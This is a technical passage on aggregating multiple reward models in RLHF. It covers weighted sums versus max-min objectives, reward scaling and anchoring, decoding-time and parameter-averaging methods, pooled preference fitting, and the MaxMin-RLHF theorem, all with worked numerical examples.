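Adding a constant to one reward can change the best policy under a minimum, because it can change which reward is lowest. Adding 0.4 to the second reward of all three responses leaves every preference comparison unchanged, but the scores become (1.0, 0.6), (0.5, 0.9) and (0.1, 1.3). The lowest scores are then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, so the best policy for the expected minimum switches from B to A. For the minimum of expected rewards, the best policy becomes giving A 75% of the time and C 25% of the time. This policy averages 0.775 on both rewards, but on the old scale its second average is only 0.375.

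Changing the unit of one reward matters for both rules. The table shows the best policies without a KL penalty:

| Change to the second reward | Weighted sum | Expected minimum | Minimum of expected rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | 50% A, 50% C |
| Add 0.4 | A | A | 75% A, 25% C |
| Double it | C | B | 74% A, 26% C |

Doubling the second reward shifts the two rules' choices in opposite directions. Under the weighted sum, it has the same effect as doubling the second reward's weight, so C wins. Under the minimum of expected rewards, it raises the second reward relative to the first, so the policy shifts toward A, which is good on the first. (With negative scores, doubling would lower the second reward instead.) Someone using a weighted sum can undo a change of unit by adjusting the weights, but the minimum has no weights to adjust.

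The damage from the constants also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after taking the minimum. If we average first, Cᵢ(x) shifts expected reward i by its average over all prompts, so a reward model that scores half the prompts two points too high and the other half two points too low leaves the minimum of expected rewards unchanged. These errors don't cancel in the expected minimum, because each prompt's constant affects that prompt's minimum. If one of five reward models scores a prompt far below the others, it supplies the minimum for nearly every response to that prompt. The ensemble then acts like a single reward model there, without the protection the other four were meant to provide.

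### Comparing differences and comparing levels

Economists faced the same problem with people's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the field as the study of collective decision procedures. In this field, a rule that adds up welfare requires *unit comparability*, which means we must be able to tell whether one person gains more than another loses, but we needn't know which of them is better off. A rule that favours the worst-off person requires *level comparability*, because we need to know who that person is. Chakraborty and colleagues take their rule from this literature, citing the economist Amartya Sen for the principle that society should maximise the lowest individual utility.

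In RLHF, the minimum of expected rewards requires the reward models to have comparable levels and units. Levels determine which average is lowest, and units determine how much one average rises when another falls, which is why doubling a reward changed the best mixture. The expected minimum can rank single responses using levels alone, but the sizes of the differences also matter when a policy mixes responses or a KL term penalizes changes to the policy.

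Being able to compare both levels and differences of reward doesn't justify every exponent. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, argues that rules based on these comparisons must still ignore a range of facts about how welfare is distributed. This limit applies to power means with exponents between −∞ and 1. At p = −1, rewards of (0.9, 0.3) have a mean of 0.45 and rank below (0.5, 0.5). Adding 1 to every reward changes the means to 1.54 and 1.5, which reverses the order. The same addition changes no ranking at p = 1 or p = −∞, because it preserves the differences between rewards and doesn't change which reward is lowest. An intermediate exponent therefore requires the zero shared by all the rewards to be meaningful rather than arbitrary.

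Bradley–Terry scores have a unit of sorts, since a one-point lead always means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. But this unit measures how predictable people's choices are, which can differ from how much they care about them. Suppose everyone prefers A to B. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the fitted gap is log(99), or about 4.6 points. If 25% are wrong, it is log(3), or about 1.1. A weighted sum would therefore give more influence to a group that labelled more carefully, even if another group cared just as much about its favourite responses. So a weighted sum of raw scores also requires an assumption about scale, though a weaker one than the minimum requires.

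### Giving the rewards a common zero

One remedy is to fix the constants while fitting the reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (r(x,y⁺) + r(x,y⁻))², the squared sum of the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The comparisons determine the gap between the two scores, and the penalty pulls their sum toward zero, so a score of zero means roughly the average quality of the responses in that prompt's comparisons. This suits an ensemble, whose members are all trained on the same pairs. It is less suitable for helpfulness and harmlessness models if their comparisons involve different responses, because zero may then mean a different level of quality for each model. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as "factual" or "not factual", don't have this problem.

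Xiong and Singh instead anchor the rewards to a baseline policy. Their Equation 3 requires every reward to have the same average, C, over the baseline's responses:

E_{π_base}[rᵢ(x,y)] = C for every i

In practice, a developer could sample responses from the reference model and subtract each reward's average over those responses from its scores. The max-min rule then raises whichever reward has improved least over the baseline. In the example, a baseline that gives A, B and C equally often averages 0.533 on both rewards, so the original scores already satisfy the condition. If someone adds 0.4 to the second reward, anchoring removes it, and the half-and-half policy is again the best.

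Equation 3 sets a single average over all prompts. That is enough for the minimum of expected rewards, where only the average constant matters, but a developer using the expected minimum would have to subtract a separate average for each prompt.

Anchoring also favours whatever compromise the baseline already makes. Suppose the baseline always gives A. Relative to this baseline, the scores are (0, 0) for A, (−0.5, 0.3) for B and (−0.9, 0.7) for C. Any move away from A lowers the first reward, so the max-min policy is to keep giving A. The same happens with any Pareto optimal baseline, since no other policy improves on it in every reward. The bias is mild when the reference model has plenty of room to improve on every reward, but a developer who anchors to an already aligned model may mostly preserve that model's compromises.

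### Standardising each reward

Standardising a reward means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which fixes the unit as well as the zero. Recent work on this mostly concerns group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a training algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt and scores each response by how far it is above or below the group's average. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first and standardise the total. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning symbolic music into programs, notes that a reward that varies a lot can then dominate the total even when the others have substantial weights.

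*GDPO* standardises each reward within the group before taking the weighted sum, then standardises the result over the whole batch of prompts so that adding more rewards doesn't inflate the training signal. Suppose a group has two responses scored by two pass-or-fail rewards, and one response fails both tests. GRPO, which sums first, assigns the responses −0.71 and 0.71 whether the other response passes one test or both. If it passes both, separate standardisation gives −1.41 and 1.41 before the batch step, so passing both tests produces a stronger signal than passing one.

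The NVIDIA team tested this on tool use, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, average accuracy rose from 30.2% under GRPO to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers rose from 76.3% to 80.7%. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less, 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points respectively. When the team kept the sum but left out the division by the standard deviation, the smaller model never learned the format.

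However, standardising each reward separately does change the objective at p = 1. *BalCapRL* (2026), which trains image-captioning models, proves that responses with equal weighted sums can receive different training signals. Dividing a reward by its standard deviation is equivalent to dividing its weight by that number, which differs from prompt to prompt. In the group A, B and C, the second reward varies less than the first, so it gains influence. The standardised scores add up to 0.086 for A, −0.169 for B and 0.083 for C. B and C were tied before standardisation, but now C is almost level with A. If the responses to a prompt barely differ in safety, standardising makes those small differences count as much as large differences in helpfulness.

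Standardising within each group would be a mistake for the minimum of expected rewards, because every reward would then average exactly zero in every group, and the averages couldn't be used to identify the lowest reward. A developer who wants a common unit for this objective should compute the means and standard deviations once, for instance on the reference model's responses, and keep them fixed as the policy changes.

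A common unit doesn't guarantee that weights will work as intended, either. In another of the NVIDIA experiments, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model got one reward for solving maths problems and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, apparently because staying under it was much easier to learn than solving the problems.

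The team then gave the length reward only to correct answers. With separate standardisation, accuracy on the AIME competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. When both rewards are either 0 or 1, this conditional reward is the lower of the two, so the new objective is the original correctness reward plus the minimum of the two rewards for each response. The choice of zero point is not a problem here because both tests score a fail as 0 and a pass as 1.

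### Scores as chances of being good enough

Bradley–Terry scores can get a similar pass mark. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, choose a reference response for each prompt and call a response good if people would prefer it to the reference. They replace each reward by

uᵢ(x,y) = log σ(rᵢ(x,y) − rᵢ^ref(x))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and rᵢ^ref(x) is the reference response's score. Any constant Cᵢ(x) appears in both scores and cancels. What remains is the logarithm of the probability that people prefer the response to the reference. Well below the reference, u rises about as fast as the reward, and well above it, u is nearly flat. Going from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference multiplies a response's odds by about ten if training uses raw scores with β = 1, but only by 1.01 after the transformation.

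Wang and colleagues then add the transformed rewards. If the judgements on each property are independent given the prompt and response, the total is the logarithm of the probability that the response is good on all of them. A response with a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two properties has the same total raw score, about 4.4, as one with chances of 45% and 99%. But their chances of being good on both are 81% and 45%, so at β = 1 the transformation favours the balanced response by a factor of 1.8. This sum corresponds to the equal-weight geometric mean (the power mean with p = 0) of the two probabilities, taken for each response. The probabilities are positive and have a true zero, as an intermediate exponent requires.

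To test this, the team trained a small PaLM 2 model to be helpful and harmless. They compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums of raw rewards, counting a response as a win if it beat the median response of the starting model on both properties. The transformed sum won more often, even when the policy stayed close to the starting model. There is little overoptimisation there, so the advantage in that range probably comes from the better balance between the two rewards. The team did not include a max-min policy in the comparison, so the result shows only that one rule between the weighted sum and max-min can beat the weighted sum.

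In a separate test on helpfulness alone, subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid function changed nothing, as the formula for a single reward predicts. Applying the function with a reference score of zero for every prompt gave worse results than using the raw reward. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the arbitrary constants, but they also note that a reference score set too low stops training early and one set too high has no effect. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

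The reference responses also replace the weights in setting the balance between rewards. For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as references. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. When they trained on both, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. A lower reference is easier to beat, so that reward levels off sooner and training concentrates on the other reward.

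Reference scores can do the same under the minimum, with or without the log-sigmoid function. A developer who wants safety to count for more can subtract a higher reference score from the safety reward, which makes it the lowest reward more often. In the A, B and C example, lowering the second reward's reference score by 0.4 has the same effect as adding 0.4 to that reward, and it moves the max-min policy from 50% A to 75% A.

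## Training on a weighted sum

Once the rewards have suitable units, training on their weighted sum needs no new algorithm. The developer fixes the weights α, scores each sampled response by Σ αᵢ rᵢ(x,y), and runs PPO or another reinforcement learning algorithm on that score with the usual KL penalty. Researchers call this multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. However, each new set of weights needs its own training run.

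### A product of specialists

The formula for the best policy under a single reward offers a way around the retraining. Suppose a developer trains one policy πᵢ for each reward, always from the same reference model and with the same β. Each of these specialists satisfies πᵢ ∝ π_ref · exp(rᵢ/β). Raise each one to the power αᵢ and multiply them:

Π πᵢ^αᵢ ∝ π_ref^(Σ αᵢ) · exp(Σ αᵢ rᵢ/β) = π_ref · exp(Σ αᵢ rᵢ/β)

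The weights add up to one, so π_ref appears just once, and the right-hand side is the formula for the best policy under the weighted sum. The specialists therefore determine the best policy for any weights, without the reward models or further training.

We can check this on responses A, B and C from the earlier example, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each a third of the time. The specialist for the first reward gives A 99.3% of the time, B 0.7% and C 0.01%. The specialist for the second gives them 0.1%, 1.8% and 98.1%. With equal weights, their normalised product gives A 58% of the time, B 21% and C 21%, the same as training on the weighted sum. Choosing a specialist at random for each prompt would give B only 1.2% of the time. The product gives B more often because a response loses most of its probability if either specialist almost never gives it.

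The specialists must have the same β. Otherwise, the exponent becomes Σ αᵢ rᵢ/βᵢ, and the specialist with the smaller β gets more than its nominal weight.

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to compute the product for every one. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces multi-objective decoding (MOD), which instead builds the response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, every specialist supplies its probabilities for the next token, and MOD picks the token with the highest Π πᵢ^αᵢ. This is also the token with the highest weighted average of the specialists' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities.

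Combining the specialists' probabilities token by token only approximates the exact product, because specialists may agree on the next token but disagree about what follows it. Suppose two specialists each begin a response with "Yes" or "No" equally often. They continue identically after "Yes", but after "No" there are two possible continuations, and each specialist gives a different one 99% of the time. With equal weights, the exact product gives "No" a 17% probability as the first token, while combining the first-token probabilities alone gives it 50%.

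Shi and colleagues tested MOD on 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, MOD scored 12.8% higher overall than averaging the specialists' parameters. On summarisation it generally beat MORLHF, although MORLHF was better at balancing harmlessness and humour. The team couldn't measure MOD's KL divergence from the reference model because MOD doesn't yield a policy to sample from, and some of its advantage may come from moving further from that model.

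### Rewarded soups and multi-objective DPO

MOD has to run every specialist for every token. *Rewarded soups* (2023) avoids this by averaging the specialists' parameters, θ = Σ αᵢ θᵢ, into a single model that takes no more compute to run than one specialist. The specialists must share an architecture and a starting point.

If a model's logits were linear in its parameters, averaging the parameters would average the logits and reproduce the product formula exactly. Neural networks aren't linear, so the soup is a good approximation only when fine-tuning has changed the parameters so little that the network behaves almost linearly. Shi and colleagues prove that under a KL penalty the best policy need not be any average of the specialists' parameters.

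Another approach starts from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the single-reward formula in reverse to derive an implied reward from the policy's probabilities, and trains the policy by fitting that reward to the comparisons.

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) extends this to weighted sums. With two rewards, the best policy satisfies α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ = β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant. Solving for the second reward gives

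r₂ = (β·log(π/π_ref) − α₁r₁)/α₂ + constant

The constant cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. Multi-objective DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits π to the comparisons for the second objective. The first reward can come from a specialist already trained on the first objective. In theory this gives the same result as MORLHF, and training takes less compute because there is no reinforcement learning. The experiments cover at most three objectives and leave out multi-turn dialogue and mathematical reasoning.

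| Method | Models to train | Models running at generation | Best policy for the weighted sum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MORLHF | one per set of weights | one | yes, if training converges |
| Multi-objective DPO | one per set of weights | one | yes, with enough comparisons |
| MOD | one per reward | one per reward | approximately |
| Rewarded soups | one per reward | one | not in general |

### What varying the weights can reach

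*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes weighted sums as by far the most popular way to combine several objectives. It also considers whether they can find every Pareto optimal policy, which they can when policies choose their responses at random.

If two policies have average rewards of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), tossing a fair coin for each prompt to decide which one answers gives (0.6, 0.6). A biased coin can give any other point on the line segment between them. We can mix any two policies this way, so the achievable average rewards form a convex set. We can draw a straight line through any point on the edge of this set so that the whole set lies on one side. If the point is Pareto optimal, we can choose a line whose slope corresponds to non-negative weights, and no policy has a higher weighted sum under those weights. With more than two rewards, a plane replaces the line.

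The conclusion still holds with a KL penalty. A mixture's divergence from the reference model is at most the average of its parts' divergences, so its penalised rewards are at least the average of theirs.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, credit Lu and colleagues with proving this convexity for multi-objective reinforcement learning in 2022. Shu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control*, restate the consequence that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it is optimal for some weights. Without a KL penalty, the "if" direction can fail when a weight is zero, because the selected policy may be only weakly Pareto optimal. Qiu and colleagues show that strictly positive weights select exactly the Pareto optimal policies.

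Training on a weighted sum can also produce the max-min policy, because that policy is optimal for the hardest weights, meaning those for which the highest achievable weighted sum is lowest. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that max-min training finds these weights automatically.

None of this holds for deterministic policies, which always give the same response to a prompt. In the A, B and C example, if the first reward has weight w, the weighted sums are 0.2 + 0.8w for A, 0.5 for B and 0.9 − 0.8w for C. B beats A only if w is below 0.375 and beats C only if w is above 0.5, so no weights select B. Yet B is Pareto optimal among deterministic policies, because neither A nor C is at least as good on both rewards. Qiu and colleagues use a similar counterexample, with a single decision and several options, to show that weights can miss Pareto optimal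 policies. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* draws the same distinction between the Pareto front and the smaller set that linear weights can find.

If random choice is possible, missing B does no harm, because giving A and C half the time each yields a higher average than B on both rewards. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves more generally, for its setting, that under any rule that strictly favours an improvement in any objective, the best policy is a mixture of deterministic policies and needs no more of them than there are objectives.

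Language models normally sample their responses, but many applications set the temperature to zero, which makes the model deterministic because it always picks the most probable next token. If a developer trains a model to split evenly between A and C and deploys it this way, it will produce A every time or C every time. A developer who would prefer B can train for the expected minimum instead, which selects B.

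### Weights are a poor dial

Some weights may lead to the policy a developer wants, but they can be hard to find. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two options, whose rewards are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), where no weights make an even mixture the only best policy. At equal weights, every mixture of the two has a weighted sum of 0.5, so training might settle on any of them. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, the best policy always takes the second option, and if the weights are reversed, it always takes the first.

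They recommend Tchebycheff scalarisation instead. It measures how far each objective falls short of its best achievable value, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Equal weights now give the even mixture, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 give average rewards of (0.6, 0.4). This is a worst-case rule in which the weights rescale the shortfalls, so the balance between objectives can be adjusted, which a plain minimum doesn't allow.

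With a KL penalty, the best policy no longer jumps from one option to the other, but the change can still be steep. These are the best policies for the A, B and C example at β = 0.1:

| Weight on first reward | Probability of A, B, C | Expected rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00, 0.02, 0.98 | 0.11, 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.04, 0.11, 0.84 | 0.18, 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.70, 0.41 |
| 0.75 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.97, 0.22 |
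| 1 | 0.99, 0.01, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.20 |

Raising the weight from 0.25 to 0.5 adds 0.52 to the first reward, while raising it from 0.75 to 1 adds only 0.03. A developer who trained five models at weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would get two nearly identical models at each end and only one compromise between the rewards.

Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, derive how fast the trade-off moves as the weight changes. For a single prompt, with the KL penalty subtracted from both rewards, the speed is

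(1/β) · √(w² + (1−w)²) · Var(r₁ − r₂)

The variance is over the policy's own responses. It is large when some of them favour the first reward and others favour the second, and it falls almost to zero once nearly all of them favour the same reward.

Their method, SURF, trains policies at a few weights and measures the distances between the resulting reward vectors. It then estimates which weights would space the vectors evenly and continues training the existing policies at those weights. They tested it on a small Qwen2.5 model that summarised Reddit posts, with separate rewards for quality and faithfulness. The largest gap between neighbouring policies was 5.9 times the smallest with evenly spaced weights and 2.9 times with SURF. The SURF ratio varied widely between evaluation batches, with a standard deviation of 5.4. The coefficient of variation of the gaps, a steadier measure, fell from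 0.65 to 0.30. Rewarded soups had a ratio of 161 and much lower rewards overall.

Even spacing helps someone who wants a menu of models to choose from. It doesn't tell them which one to deploy.

### Pooling averages choices, not rewards

So far the developer has had a separate reward model for each objective or group. Someone who fits a pooled reward model never chooses any weights, but the fitting still combines the groups. Suppose group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and picks X over Y with probability p_u. In the pooled data, X wins with probability Σ η(u) p_u. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed one, so for a single pair and plenty of data

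σ(r(X) − r(Y)) = Σ η(u) p_u

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the pooled fit targets this average of choice probabilities. A weighted sum with the same shares would instead have

r(X) − r(Y) = Σ η(u) (r_u(X) − r_u(Y))

The function σ flattens out for large differences, so a group that strongly prefers Y has little more effect on the pooled model than a group that moderately prefers it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show how much this can matter. Suppose 70% of users value X one point above Y, and the other 30% value it M points below Y:

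| M | Weighted sum, X minus Y | Share of choices for X | Pooled reward, X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 59.2% | 0.37 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 52.6% | 0.10 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 51.2% | 0.05 |

The pooled reward ranks X first no matter how strongly the minority objects. For linear rewards and normally distributed features, Aouad and colleagues prove that pooling gives each user a weight proportional to the average variance of their choices, so users who are nearly certain of their choices get almost no weight.

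This is a fault if those users care more than others, but an advantage over the weighted sum if they only label more carefully.

With three or more responses, a single reward may be unable to match all the pairwise probabilities at once. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the pooled model then ranks responses by their *Borda count*. This measure, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer the response to an alternative. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

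Ranking by Borda count can contradict the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank X above Y above Z, while 40% rank Y above Z above X. X beats each alternative 60% of the time. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, an average of 70%. The pooled reward therefore puts Y first, although most people prefer X to Y. Without comparisons to Z, X would have come first. A weighted sum of separate rewards compares X and Y on their own scores, so Z doesn't affect their order.

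The majority in this example could also get its way by lying. If the 60% pretend to rank Z above Y, Y's count drops to 40% and X wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that pooling gives annotators this incentive to misreport. Keeping the groups separate doesn't remove the incentive, since Zhong and colleagues cite later work showing that their own method, among others, can be manipulated.

A more practical worry is that a minority may have more at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, but the students who need the grant may never hear of it.

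In Zhong and colleagues' example, half the population values responses A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. Pooling and the equally weighted sum both leave the three responses tied. If both halves instead valued B at 0.6, the weighted sum would rank B first. The pooled model would still show a tie if people always chose the response they valued more, because nobody's ranking has changed. If people chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, A would beat B only 47.7% of the time, and the pooled model would put B ahead. In the pooled data, the only information about how much people prefer one response to another comes from how often they choose the one they value less.

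As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues keep the data pooled but change the loss. Their sign estimator counts only whether the reward model ranks each pair the same way as the annotator. If people's values vary symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers X to Y exactly when X has the higher average value, so the estimator recovers the ranking of the equally weighted sum. In a test on simulated users modelled on real people, the angle between the estimated and true average preferences fell from 63° to 41°, and disagreement with the population's preferences fell from 12% to 8%.

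However, the sign estimator can disagree with the average when the symmetry condition fails. In the table above, with M = 3, most choices are still for X, so the sign estimator also ranks X first, contrary to the average. It doesn't recover separate rewards either, so a developer can't use it to try other weights or switch to the minimum.

### Weighted losses and conflicting gradients

A developer can also pool comparisons without noticing. Several recent methods apply DPO to each objective's comparisons and minimise a weighted sum of the losses, Σ wᵢLᵢ. When the objectives label the same pairs, this behaves like pooling with chosen shares rather than like a weighted sum of rewards. The loss on a pair is lowest when the policy's implied choice probability equals Σ wᵢpᵢ. If two objectives with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 always disagree about a pair, the implied reward gap is log 4, or about 1.4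 points, regardless of how much better each objective's winner is. Multi-objective DPO avoids this by applying the weights to the rewards inside a single loss.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies weighted losses on Reddit summaries, with quality and conciseness as the objectives. In 60% of the pairs, the better summary is the longer one, so the two losses pull the model in opposite directions. Training on the weighted loss then tends to improve the objective with the larger weight and worsen the other.

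Their method, RACO, starts each step from the weighted gradient. It searches within a fixed distance of that gradient for the update that maximizes the smallest gain among the objectives, a max-min rule applied to a single training step. It then caps each objective's share of the correction at the user's weight for that objective, because uncapped corrections had favoured the less important objective too much. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO and two other methods all improved the quality of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

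The objective is still the original weighted loss, though. Chen and colleagues prove that any point where their method settles is a stationary point of that loss. The correction can affect which stationary point training reaches, and how good the model is if training stops early, but it doesn't make the objective a worst-case one.

*MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) recomputes the weights at every step, favouring objectives that seem furthest from their optimum. On a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with four objectives, this raised the overall net win rate by 2.3 percentage points over the starting model. The gain over fixed equal weights was small, and the two methods' win rates on each objective were within half a point of each other.

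They also argue that fixed weights can't reach balanced solutions where the Pareto front is non-convex. This argument applies to the losses of a particular network as its parameters vary. The average rewards of stochastic policies form a convex set, so the argument doesn't apply to weighted sums of rewards unless the network is too limited to represent mixtures of policies.

### What the MaxMin-RLHF theorem rules out

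The best-known formal argument against a single reward is Theorem 1 of *MaxMin-RLHF*, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result. It concerns a policy trained on a pooled reward model, and bounds from below how much group u loses:

Align-Gap ≥ (λ_ψ / (64 β² L_π)) · (ε (1 − η(u)) / D²)

- **Align-Gap** is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could give group u, minus what the pooled policy gives it. Both use the group's true reward.
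- **η(u)** is the group's share of the comparisons. A smaller share makes the bound larger.
- **ε** measures how unusual the group is. Take the distance between its choice probabilities and those of some other group j, then subtract the largest distance between j and any group other than u. The theorem requires ε to be positive. With only two groups, it is simply the distance between them.
- **D** is the maximum length of the feature vectors, since the theorem assumes that each reward is a linear function of features of the prompt and response.
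- **λ_ψ** is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix. It is zero if some change in the reward's parameters would leave every score the same.
- **β** is the strength of the KL penalty.
- **L_π** limits how fast the logarithm of a policy's probability can change. The proof sets it to 1/c, where c is the smallest probability that the policy gives to any response.

The proof shows that the pooled reward's parameters differ from the group's own by at least ε(1 − η(u))/(4D), and that the loss grows with the square of that difference. The printed theorem leaves ε(1 − η(u)) unsquared, which makes the bound too large. For ε = 0.4 and a group that supplies 20% of the comparisons, the factor should be 0.10, not 0.32. The bound is also likely to be tiny for a language model, because some responses have a probability far below one in a billion, which makes L_π more than a billion.

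The qualitative claim holds despite both problems, and we can derive it more directly. The proof of the single-reward formula showed that any policy π falls short of the best policy π* by exactly β·KL(π ‖ π*). Group u's loss is therefore β·KL(π ‖ π_u), where π_u is the best policy for that group. This loss is zero only if π = π_u.

This also shows why the theorem doesn't count against weighted sums of separately learned rewards. Its proof depends on a mismatch between the pooled reward and the group's reward, which separate reward models don't have. It also measures loss relative to a policy made for one group alone, and no single policy can be best for two groups that want different things. If the two rewards for A, B and C belong to two groups and β is 0.1, the equally weighted sum leaves the groups 0.20 and 0.39 below their own best. The max-min policy leaves them 0.35 and 0.26 below,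 so it also falls short by this standard.

The dependence on η(u) is a weakness of pooling. A group that supplies 5% of the comparisons has a 5% share in the pooled choice probabilities, and the developer can change that only by collecting or reweighting data. With separate reward models, the developer can give the same group a weight of one half.

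## Training for the worst-case reward

When the objective is the minimum of expected rewards, PPO has no fixed score to train on, because the reward model with the lowest average depends on the policy. But the max-min policy is also the best policy for the weighted sum with the hardest weights, so the problem is to find those weights.

### Turning the minimum into a weighted sum

The lowest of several numbers is also their smallest possible weighted average. No average can be below the lowest number, and putting all the weight on that number reaches it. We can therefore write the max-min objective as

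max_π min_w [ Σ wᵢ E_π[rᵢ] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) ]

where w ranges over all non-negative weights that add up to one. This describes a game in which one player chooses a policy and an opponent, having seen it, chooses the weights that make it look worst.

If the opponent chooses first instead, the policy player can only gain from seeing the weights, so the value of the game can't fall. The minimax theorem, proved by John von Neumann (1928) and generalised by Maurice Sion (1958), gives conditions under which it doesn't rise either. Both players must choose from suitable convex sets, and the objective must be linear in the weights and concave in the policy. The objective meets these conditions because expected rewards are linear in the policy's probabilities and the KL term is convex. The set of policies is convex if it contains every mixture of its members, but the policies that a neural network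 with a fixed number of parameters can represent satisfy this only approximately.

With the weights fixed, the policy player faces an ordinary single-reward problem. The best policy is π_w ∝ π_ref · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ/β), and the value it reaches is β·log Z, where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to one. The opponent then picks the weights that make this value smallest:

w* = argmin_w log E_ref[exp(Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x,y)/β)]

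E_ref is the average over the reference model's responses. With many prompts, we average the logarithm over prompts and use the same weights for every prompt. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for choosing weights while a model generates text.

These are the hardest weights, and the max-min policy is π_w at w = w*. This reduces the search over policies to a search over m weights, one for each reward. The function is convex, so every local minimum is also a global one.

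### Which rewards end up equal

If we differentiate β·log Z with respect to wᵢ, we get E[rᵢ], the expected reward i under the policy π_w. Moving a little weight from reward j to reward i therefore changes the value by E[rᵢ] − E[rⱼ] per unit of weight. At the hardest weights no such move can lower the value, which has two consequences:

- Any two rewards with positive weight have the same expected value.
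- A reward with zero weight has an expected value at least as high as theirs.

So only rewards tied for lowest can have positive weight. These conditions also show that π_w at w* is the max-min policy, by the same argument as in the A, B and C example.

For example, suppose one group of users wants long answers and another wants short ones. Each group gives a reward of 1 to the length it wants and 0 to the other, and the reference model gives long answers 80% of the time. The max-min policies are:

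| β | Hardest weights (long, short) | Share of long answers | Expected rewards (long, short) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.43, 0.57 | 50% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.15, 0.85 | 50% | 0.50, 0.50 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 60% | 0.60, 0.40 |

At β = 0.5, the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so the short-answer group needs more weight to make the two groups' rewards equal. At β = 1, the first group's reward is still higher even when the short-answer group has all the weight, so the first group's weight is zero. If we added a grammar reward of 0.9 for every answer, it would get zero weight in all three rows.

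With an equally weighted sum, by contrast, both answers score 0.5, so the policy stays at 80% long answers for every β. Its average rewards under the two reward models are 0.8 and 0.2.

At p = 1, the developer fixes the weights and the rewards follow from them, whereas at p = −∞, the lowest rewards must be equal unless the penalty prevents it, and the weights take whatever values that requires. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds that max-min training can also reach the other points on the Pareto front if the developer rescales the rewards. For example, a developer who wants the long-answer group to get twice as much reward can halve that group's reward before taking the minimum.

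### What fixed weights rule out

Xiong and Singh motivate their work by saying that linear aggregation "rules out policies that favor specific objectives such as the worst one", which is true when the weights are fixed in advance. Equal weights for the two groups above would leave the short-answer group at 0.2, and training would not correct this.

It isn't true of weighted sums in general, since the max-min policy is the best policy for the weights w*. For exponents in between, the policy with the highest power mean is also optimal for a weighted sum, with weights proportional to the marginal weights αᵢ(rᵢ/M)^(p−1) at that policy. The developer can't write down the hardest weights beforehand, because they depend on the rewards, the prompts, the reference model and β. If the reference model gave long answers 90% of the time instead of 80%, the long-answer group's weight at β = 0.1 would fall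 from 0.43 to 0.39.

Without a penalty, the equivalence is weaker. Several policies can tie at the hardest weights, as in Qiu and colleagues' example with two options, so training on those weights gives the right value but may select a policy with a low worst-case reward. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* makes the best policy unique by adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. A KL penalty has the same effect.

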